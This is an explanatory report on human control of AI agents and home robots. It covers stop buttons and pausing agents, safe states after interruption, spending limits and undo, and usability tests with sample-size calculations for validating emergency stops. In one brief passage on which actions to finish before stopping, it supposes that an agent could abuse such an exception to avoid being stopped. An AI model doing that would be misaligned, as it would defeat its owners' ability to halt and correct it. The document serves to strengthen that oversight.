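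Questions on support forums suggest that some users could not find a way to stop their agents. In *How Do You Abort/Stop a Running AI Agent* (2025), a customer of the business software company ServiceNow asked how to cancel runs still in progress. *I can't find a way to stop agents in Cursor web* describes a programming agent, started from a browser, that the user could neither stop nor delete while it worked. The user worried that it was using up a paid allowance. Two posts can't show how common the problem is, but both people were comfortable enough with software to set up an agent. At least one company, Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, now lets developers disable a single agent with one request.

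The newest consumer agents run on their makers' computers, so users can't stop them by shutting down a computer at home, such as a Mac mini. OpenAI's Dots have their own computers and keep working between conversations. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* tells users that they can pause a dot "at any time".

Pausing a dot does not sign it out of websites. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that after a user approves a login once, the dot stays signed in until the website ends the session or the user clears the browser's cookies. A worried owner should therefore pause the dot first and then sign it out of each website.

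OpenAI's earlier product, now withdrawn, divided its controls similarly. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, users could interrupt a task and were told to do so immediately if anything looked suspicious. They managed repeat tasks, saved logins and app permissions in separate places.

Meta's Muse also keeps working after the user closes the app. It runs on a dedicated virtual machine (a simulated computer) in Meta's data centres and has a browser that the user can watch, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Watching helps people notice mistakes, though few will do it for long.

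TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* describes a separate system called Sentinel, which controls what Muse can send to the internet and to connected services. Users can also disconnect those services. Sentinel would be a good place for an emergency stop, because blocking everything there would prevent new outside actions whatever the model produced. Before connecting a bank card, users should give Muse a long, harmless task and see what happens when they tell it to stop.

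When a user deletes a bot in Grok Bot, its files and browser sessions remain on the cloud computer that all of the user's bots share. xAI tells users who want to remove access completely to pause or delete routines, sign out of websites, uninstall connections to other services and revoke those connections' permissions at each service. These steps are sensible for ending a project, but an emergency stop should do most of them automatically.

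At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues described Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini as turn-based, meaning they carried out one set of actions and then waited for the next message. An agent that waits after every turn does less damage when left unattended. Users of newer versions should check whether the agent can keep working in the background and, if so, whether that work has a separate stop control.

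### What a slow stop costs

Suppose an agent is deleting two emails a second when its owner decides to stop it. The table shows how many more emails it deletes after that decision.

| Stop | Delay | Further emails deleted |
|---|---|---|
| A button that blocks the program directly | 1 s | 2 |
| A stop that waits for the current step to end | 30 s | 60 |
| A run to another machine | 60 s | 120 |

Yue sent her messages over about three minutes. An agent working at the rate in this example would delete about 360 emails in that time, although her agent's real speed is unknown.

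The time before anyone notices often matters more. If the owner looks at the screen five minutes after the agent starts deleting emails, 600 are already gone. The totals are then 602, 660 and 720, so the fastest stop saves only about a sixth of the emails lost with the slowest. A direct stop is still worth building, but it can't make up for a design that hides the agent's mistakes.

The size of each step matters as well. If the program deletes emails in batches of 20, a stop that waits for the current batch to finish takes at most 10 seconds, and the program deletes at most 20 more emails. But if a single request tells the email service to delete everything older than a certain date, the service could finish before a one-second stop takes effect. Designers should therefore break large jobs into small batches and require approval for any request that can't be divided.

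### The danger of stopping halfway

A fast stop can also cause problems. Suppose an owner presses the button after an agent has sent a payment request for a flight but before it has received a reply. If the program keeps no record of the request, the owner may assume that nothing happened and pay again. If it reports the flight as booked, the owner may arrive at the airport without a ticket.

The usual solution is to give each payment a unique number before sending it. If the same request arrives twice, the payment service matches the numbers and charges the card only once. After a stop, the app can use the number to check the payment's status without starting a new payment. Until the service returns a status, the app should show the payment as "unknown" and warn the owner not to pay again.

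A stopped agent can also leave something running that needs attention. Coinrule sells agents that trade on financial markets, and its *Stop, close, duplicate, and delete* warns that stopping an agent does not close its open position, an investment that can still gain or lose value. The owner may press "stop" and believe that the risk is over, even though nothing is now monitoring the investment. Closing the position automatically could be worse if prices are unusually bad at that moment. Immediately after the stop, the app should ask the owner whether to close the position, and if nobody answers, it should follow a default that the owner chose in advance.

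Restarting a stopped task also risks repeating actions the agent already completed. SAS's *Stop Task Execution*, a help page for marketing software, warns that running a stopped mailing again sends the email to the whole list, including people who already received it. If the owner stops an agent after it has sent 400 of 1,000 invitations and then starts again from the beginning, 400 people get two. The record from the stop should therefore carry over to any new attempt, even though the old task is cancelled.

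The EU's AI Act leaves the term "safe state" undefined. These cases show what it might mean for software. The agent can't start anything new, each action it had begun is finished, cancelled or clearly marked as unresolved, and a person is in charge of anything that still needs attention. An app can usually block new actions at once and meet the other conditions within a few more seconds.

An agent should not wait until it finishes a whole task to stop. Emptying an inbox takes many separate deletions, and stopping after any of them leaves the remaining emails intact. The agent should take a few extra seconds only to finish a short action, such as a payment, whose outcome would be unclear if it were interrupted. The designer should list these actions in advance, because an agent that could choose them itself could use the exception to avoid being stopped.

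### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez examined about 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI. Two language models from different companies independently classified each incident, following rules Perez had set in advance. In about 970 of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis (roughly 80 per cent), nobody and nothing stopped the system.

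Where a stop would have been possible, what was missing depended on the kind of harm. For deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, somebody usually had a practical way to intervene but no clear authority to do so. For agents and physical machines, what was mostly missing was the technical means, which designers can supply. Stops also became more common as systems became more autonomous, possibly because an agent can be interrupted in the middle of a task, whereas a published deepfake has already done much of its harm.

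The 80 per cent figure includes cases where no stop existed, where nobody tried one and where the harm was over before anyone knew, so it doesn't mean that stops fail four times out of five. The database also contains only publicly reported incidents. Successful stops are probably underrepresented, because newspapers rarely report that a user stopped an agent after two wrong emails. Using two models from different companies reduces the chance that one model's quirks shaped the result, but both could make the same mistake about a vague news report.

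### Undo and spending limits

Because people may notice an agent's mistake late or not at all, the app also needs protection that works without them. An agent that starts deleting two emails a second at midnight could remove up to 50,400 by 7 a.m. A limit of 100 deletions a day would cap the loss at 100. Similarly, a $50 daily limit on the agent's card would keep it from emptying the account overnight.

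The bank or email service should enforce these limits where it can, since a limit written into the agent's instructions can be lost, as Yue's was. A simple way to do this is to give the agent a separate card. The owner can also freeze the card through the bank, which provides a second way to stop the agent's spending without relying on the app.

Delays make a stop more effective. If the email service holds every outgoing message for 60 seconds, a stop can discard everything the agent sent in the last minute. Even the owner who had to run to another machine would then block every email the agent sent after the owner decided to stop it. The service must receive the stop too, or it will deliver the waiting messages as usual. The delay matters little for a dinner invitation but is annoying for someone waiting for a login code.

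An agent that deletes email should only be able to move it to a bin from which the owner can restore it, and emptying the bin should require the owner's approval. An ordinary program or the email service should undo the agent's mistakes, because asking the agent to do so would restart it right after the stop. A private message can't be taken back once the recipient has read it. Refunds are slow and sometimes refused, although TechRepublic reports that purchases through Muse have some protection from the payment service Link.

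Asking before each risky action prevents some of the harm that undo can't repair. Grok Bot handles unanswered requests well in background work. If nobody answers within 30 minutes, the request expires and the action does not happen. But xAI also lets the bot pay with a saved card at checkout without separate approval each time, and advises people who want to approve every payment not to save a card. A household agent would be safer if it required approval by default for payments above a small amount.

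If an app asks for approval too often, people start approving requests without reading them, much as they stop paying attention to an alarm with too many false alarms. An app can ask only before actions that are expensive, public or permanent, and let the agent do the rest within its limits. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes custom rules and a separate check before a dot acts. Such checks can miss things, as a robot's protective stop can, so the owner still needs a stop button that works from the phone.

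## Testing the stop with ordinary people

After settling the stop state, the controls and the stop path, a designer still has to find out whether a dinner guest can use them. The elicitation study described earlier takes place before the design is fixed and shows how people try to stop a machine. A validation test comes later and uses the finished product, and its result should determine whether the product goes on sale. The manufacturer, a test house or a consumer group that buys the product in a shop can run this test.

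### An experiment with an approaching humanoid

*CALM*, a paper Gao, Zhu and Zhuang wrote for a 2027 conference, reports the closest experiment so far. A humanoid robot walked straight towards 41 seated participants, one at a time, and each clicked a computer mouse to stop it when it reached the limit of what they found comfortable. The robot was 1.18 metres tall, weighed about 30 kilograms, and approached from 3.5 metres away at 0.4 metres per second. Each participant did this eight times, in a narrow room and a wide one, with the robot's arms in four positions from hanging down to stretched 45 centimetres forward.

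The robot stopped an average of 62 to 66 centimetres away with its arms down and about 98 centimetres away with them stretched out, measured from its centre to the centre of the chair. Stretching out the arms extended the robot's reach by 45 centimetres, but people allowed only 31 to 36 centimetres of extra space, so its hands ended up 9 to 14 centimetres closer than its chest had been with its arms down. Gao and colleagues cannot tell which part of the robot people were judging by, but a tester should measure the distance to the nearest part.

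People stopped the robot more than 0.88 metres away in a fifth of the trials with its arms down, and more than 1.47 metres away in a fifth of the trials with its arms fully stretched out. A home robot that routinely comes closer than this may cause many stops that its maker would call false. Comfort was a poor guide to when people pressed the stop. Of the 41 participants, 36 felt more constrained by the robot in the narrow room, but the room made no detectable difference to the stopping distance.

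The experiment measured comfort under conditions unlike an emergency. The participants knew about the button, had practised with it and had six or seven seconds to watch the robot approach. Their average age was 25, and they came mainly from a university. The researchers recorded the distance only after the robot had halted, so the measurement includes signal delay and braking as well as the person's decision. An emergency test can keep the fixed starting point and constant speed, but participants should get no warning or practice, and should hold a button only if real users would. The test should also record separately when the participant presses the button and when the robot stops moving.

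### A test plan

Makers of medical devices have detailed public advice on such tests, because many patients use the devices at home without help. The US Food and Drug Administration gives non-binding guidance in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). The agency revised this guidance in August 2026, but according to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), the expectations for validation tests did not fundamentally change. The plan below adapts those expectations to home robots and agentic apps.

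1. **Match the participants to the people at risk.** FDA recommends at least 15 people from each group likely to use the device differently, and no employees. For a home robot, the kinds of people recruited for the elicitation study, from first-time visitors to owners, can each form a group.

2. **Test what a customer would get.** Use the final hardware, software and labels. If the product comes with a card for visitors, hang it in the hall and don't point it out. Participants should get no training if real visitors get none.

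3. **Get consent without revealing the purpose.** The consent rules from the elicitation study apply here too. Participants should also know that cameras will record them and that they will be paid even if they leave early. The invitation can truthfully describe a study of how people get on with a robot at home, without mentioning the stop. An ethics board should approve this omission beforehand.

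4. **Give people something else to do.** Someone who is waiting for a fault will react sooner than a guest who is laying the table. A researcher can play the host and then leave the room, because participants may otherwise leave the problem to the person in charge. FDA also rules out asking people to think aloud, since they don't do so in real life.

5. **Stage a fault that looks costly but can't hurt anyone.** Keep the robot slow and, as in the elicitation study, have a second researcher hold an independent emergency stop. Try the fault on a few people first. If it is too mild, they may just watch out of curiosity.

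6. **Count only the first trial.** Afterwards the participant knows what to expect. FDA recommends a single session for public defibrillators for a similar reason: nobody gets a second attempt in a real emergency. The trial counts as a failure if time runs out or the second researcher has to step in.

7. **Ask, then explain.** Begin with "What happened?" and save questions about the button for later. Discuss close calls too, such as someone who reached towards a joint before finding the stop. Then tell participants that the fault was staged and why nobody warned them, show them how to stop the machine, and let them withdraw their recording. People who failed should hear that the test was of the product, or they may go home believing that they would have let a child get hurt.

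Some participants will say they did nothing because they assumed the researchers had everything under control. The FDA lets manufacturers attribute such errors to the test itself, but warns that if there are many, the test may need to be repeated under more realistic conditions. The team should write the rules for excluding results before testing begins, and someone outside the product team should apply them.

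### What to measure

The pass marks in this table are engineering judgements. The marks for knowing that the machine has stopped come from a standard for safety symbols.

| Measure | How to record it | Suggested pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Success without help | The person stops the machine in the first trial, within the time limit and without a hint | At least 95%, shown at 95% confidence |
| Time to stop | From the start of the fault to the end of harmful motion or action | Within a limit that the team calculates beforehand |
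| First thing tried | Video or app log | Every common first attempt works or is safe |
| Actions that make matters worse | Reaching into a joint, restarting the machine, repeating a payment | None that could cause serious harm |
| False activations | Unneeded stops per month of use, in real homes | Fewer than one a month |
| Knowing that it has stopped | "What is it doing now? What would make it start again?" | At least 85% right; no more than 5% think that an active machine is off |

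The time limit should be based on the product's normal speed, even if the staged fault is slower. Suppose the robot normally moves at 0.4 metres per second, needs 0.1 metres to brake and starts 3 metres from a child. It must begin braking within (3 − 0.1) / 0.4 = 7.25 seconds. A participant who takes 12 seconds may stop the slower test robot before it hits a vase, but would be too late to protect the child. People may react faster to a faster robot, so the limit is somewhat strict. The test report should give the median and the slowest times, because an average can hide one person who needed half a minute.

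Counting false activations takes a longer trial in people's homes. If 30 families use the robot for two months each and record 45 unneeded stops, the rate is 45 / 60 = 0.75 per home per month. But if one family with a toddler accounts for 20 of the 45, the average describes neither that family nor the others. The team should report each home separately and note whether anyone covered a button or put the pendant away.

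### Pass marks from other fields

Symbol standards set a pass mark for understanding. Under the American standard, ANSI Z535.3, at least 85 per cent of people must interpret the symbol correctly, and no more than 5 per cent may show "critical confusion", which means thinking it means the opposite (Rostamzadeh, Abouhossein and colleagues, 2023, *A comparative investigation of machine learning algorithms for predicting safety signs comprehension*).

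ISO 9186-1, *Graphical symbols* (2014), describes how to measure the share of people who understand a symbol. The 67 per cent often quoted as ISO's pass mark comes from other standards. Weed, Paskoff and colleagues trace it to ISO 7001 in *Identification and Comprehension of Symbolic Exit Signs for Small Transport-Category Airplanes* (2014), while Rostamzadeh and colleagues cite ISO 3864.

Rostamzadeh and colleagues asked 2,310 construction workers in Tehran what various safety signs meant. The standard emergency stop sign scored only about 49 per cent, and the workers rated their familiarity with it at 37 out of 100. They were judging a printed sign rather than a red button, but house guests are unlikely to know the sign better than experienced construction workers do. This supports putting the word "STOP" beside the button.

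A label also has to be readable from across the room. Weed and colleagues had 75 people describe exit signs from four distances, starting at 45 feet (14 metres). Some asked whether to fetch their glasses but went without, because they wouldn't normally wear them while walking around or flying. A robot maker can test its "STOP" label the same way, from the doorway and the armchair.

American rules on child-resistant packaging are closer to a stop test, because people have to operate something and the law sets the pass marks. According to CPSC's *Special Packaging PPPA FAQs*, at least 85 per cent of children tested must fail to open the package in the first five minutes, and at least 80 per cent in the full ten minutes. At least 90 per cent of adults must open it within five minutes. CHPA (2025), a trade association for makers of non-prescription medicines, describes an adult panel of 100 people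 aged 50 to 70. The Federal Register (1995) adds that the rules limit how many people one tester or site may test, which reduces the influence of a single tester's habits.

The packaging rules show that a regulator can require tests with ordinary people and choose older adults as the benchmark. For an emergency stop, the time limit would have to be much shorter than five minutes, and a child should be able to operate it.

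The FDA sets no numerical pass mark for its validation tests, because their purpose is to find out why people make errors. A manufacturer has to remove the cause of each serious error or show that it can't practicably do so. Tests of home robots need to measure a success rate and also find the causes of errors. The success rate shows whether enough people can stop the robot, but if even one participant mistakes the stop button for a lamp, the designer should change the button.

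### How many people to test

Fifteen people are enough to find most of the problems with a stop, but far too few to show that nearly everyone can use it. The FDA bases its minimum of 15 test users on a software study by Faulkner (2003), in which samples of that size found at least 90 per cent of the known problems and 97 per cent on average.

If a stop works for 95 people in 100, the chance that n randomly chosen people all succeed in using it is 0.95ⁿ. For 15 people, this is 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46. Nearly half of 15-person tests would therefore show no failures, even though one person in 20 can't stop the machine.

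The same calculation shows how bad the design could still be after 15 successes in a row. If the true success rate were 82 per cent, a run of 15 successes would happen about 5 per cent of the time (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05). At 95 per cent confidence, a perfect result is therefore still compatible with a failure rate as high as about 18 per cent.

To show a success rate of at least 95 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, the team needs to test 59 people and have all of them succeed. If the stop worked for fewer than 95 people in 100, 59 successes in a row would happen less than one time in 20 (0.95⁵⁹ is 0.048, while 0.95⁵⁸ is 0.051). Quality Digest gives the general formula, n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), where n is the number of people, C is the confidence and R is the success rate.

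If the test allows one failure, the calculation must add the chance of exactly one failure to the chance of none. The smallest number of people that works is 93, for which 0.95⁹³ + 93 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹² is just under 0.05.

| People tested | Failures allowed | Success rate shown at 95% confidence | Chance that a design with 99% true success passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 82% | 86% |
| 59 | 0 | 95% | 55% |
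| 93 | 1 | 95% | 76% |
| 299 | 0 | 99% | 5% |

The larger, 93-person test is usually worth the money. A stop that works for 99 people in 100 still has a 45 per cent chance of failing the 59-person test, because one participant's failure is enough to fail it. At half an hour each, testing 93 people takes about 47 hours, or roughly six working days.

The team must choose the number of participants beforehand and report every attempt. A design that works for exactly 95 per cent of people has about a 5 per cent chance of passing the 59-person test. If the manufacturer runs that test up to five times without changing anything, the chance of at least one pass rises to 22 per cent.

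These figures apply to each group separately. If 15 people from each of four groups all stop the robot, the 60 successes support a claim about the four groups combined, but up to 18 per cent of the children might still be unable to stop it. A reasonable compromise is to test 15 people in every group to find the problems, then 93 adult visitors, who may have to stop the robot on behalf of a child. The calculation also assumes that participants are typical of their group and act independently. Results from 93 students at one university would be weak evidence about grandparents, and three people who try to stop the robot together count as one trial.

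When few people are tested, a symbol can pass even if the share of the wider population who understand it is below the pass mark. *Evaluation of pharmaceutical pictogram comprehension among adults in the Philippines* applied ANSI's 85 per cent pass mark to 52 people, so a symbol needed 45 correct answers to pass. With exactly 45, the share of the wider population who understand the symbol could be as low as about 76 per cent.

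### Example: a home robot

Suppose a manufacturer wants to test a two-legged robot in a furnished flat. The robot can be stopped with buttons on its front and back, a button beside each door, a pendant or a spoken command. Each participant arrives as a dinner guest. The host asks for help laying the table, then leaves, wearing the pendant, to take a phone call. After ten minutes the robot starts pushing a light chair towards a stand with a vase on it. The vase is plastic, and the robot moves at 0.2 metres per second.

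Imagine that 86 of 93 visitors stop the robot in time, so the design fails. The interviews and video give four different causes for the seven failures:

- Three people thought the robot was tidying up. It could announce what it is about to do, so that a departure from the plan is easier to notice.
- Two held on to the chair until time ran out. The robot should halt when something it is pushing meets steady resistance.
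- One pressed the light switch next to the wall button, which needs to move further away.
- One shouted "No!", which the speech recogniser ignored. The designers could add the word, but would then have to count the extra false stops.

The two people who held on to the chair also count under "actions that make matters worse", because their hands were close to the robot's arms. After making the changes, the manufacturer needs to test the stop on 93 new visitors. The FDA does not accept new labels or extra training as a remedy without evidence that they work, and the same rule makes sense here.

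The trial should continue for a minute after a successful stop. While the robot kneels, the researchers watch whether the visitor steps in too soon or turns away from it. They then ask the visitor what the robot is doing and what would make it move again.

Children need a different scene, such as a robot that takes away a toy they are playing with. Wheelchair users should do the main test in the same flat with the furniture in place, since a sofa may keep them from reaching the button.

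### Example: an agentic app

In a test of an app, participants who believe that an agent has just written to their real employer may still be upset after they learn the truth. Researchers can avoid this by giving each participant a phone that belongs to an invented person, Sam, with pretend money and contacts. The participant writes place cards by hand for Sam's birthday party while the agent sends the invitations. After a while, the agent starts inviting Sam's work contacts, one every five seconds.

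The phone lies on the table, as it probably would at home, so participants have to notice the mistake before they can stop the agent. If a participant notices after 60 seconds and takes another 15 seconds to stop the agent, about 15 wrong invitations go out. The clock should run until the server sends the last invitation, because the screen may show "stopped" while messages are still going out.

Many people will probably type a message or close the app first. If a participant closes the app and puts the phone down, the researcher should wait until they seem satisfied and then ask whether the agent is still working. Answering no while the server is still sending invitations counts as critical confusion under the symbol standard. A second scene, in which the stop interrupts a payment, would show whether people pay again before they know what happened to the first payment.

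The main test group should be people who recently installed an agent, and the second should be relatives who have picked up someone else's phone. To measure false activations, the manufacturer can run a month-long trial and count how often users restart a task immediately and say they hadn't meant to stop it. The count includes cases where the app mistook an ordinary message for a stop command.

### Checks after the sale

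An update can undo a good test result. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (2026) describes how the agency grades the evidence it wants. For a modified medical device, this may be a summary, a reason why the change affects no critical task, or a full report with a new validation test. A similar system would suit robots and apps:

| What the update changes | What the manufacturer should do |
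|---|---|
| Nothing connected with stopping | Record the reason and run an automatic check of the stop path |
| Speed, balance, tasks or the AI model | Repeat the machine's stopping tests, and test 15 new people if its behaviour looks or sounds different |
| Anything people see, hear or do in order to stop it | Repeat the full test with new people |

An app that changes every week can't go through a 93-person test each time, so its maker should keep the stop button, its wording and its position the same for as long as possible. The AI model belongs in the middle row because it can affect people's reactions as well as the machine's. For example, a new model that explains its actions more confidently may lead people to wait longer before they stop it.

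When a manufacturer changes a stop because people had trouble with it, the FDA suggests showing participants both versions after the trial. They can then say whether the new one is better and whether it could cause a different mistake.

Owners should test the stop weekly, but a robot with seven buttons shouldn't have to kneel for each one. A check mode can avoid this. The robot kneels once and cuts its motor power, then names each button it detects as the owner walks round pressing them. Before releasing the last button, the owner should give a start command to confirm that the robot stays still. App users can start a long, harmless task once a month, stop it and look at the log. Families can occasionally ask a visitor, "How would you stop this?"

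Field data can reveal faults too rare for any laboratory test to find. If 10,000 robots each go through one weekly check for a year, the manufacturer collects 520,000 presses. If none fails, the failure rate is probably below 3 / 520,000, or about 6 in a million. This estimate uses the "rule of three", which approximates the earlier calculation for large samples. It covers only the path from the button onwards, and it is valid only if the robots also report checks that owners started but could not finish.

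A log does not record that a guest looked for the button and never found it, so the manufacturer needs a simple way for anyone, including visitors without an account, to report an incident. The manufacturer should ask the same questions as in the validation test: what people noticed, what they tried first, how long it took and whether they could tell that the machine had stopped. If reports of failed attempts rise after an update, the manufacturer should withdraw the update while it investigates. Consumer groups can collect reports across several brands, since a single manufacturer may see too few accidents to recognise a pattern.
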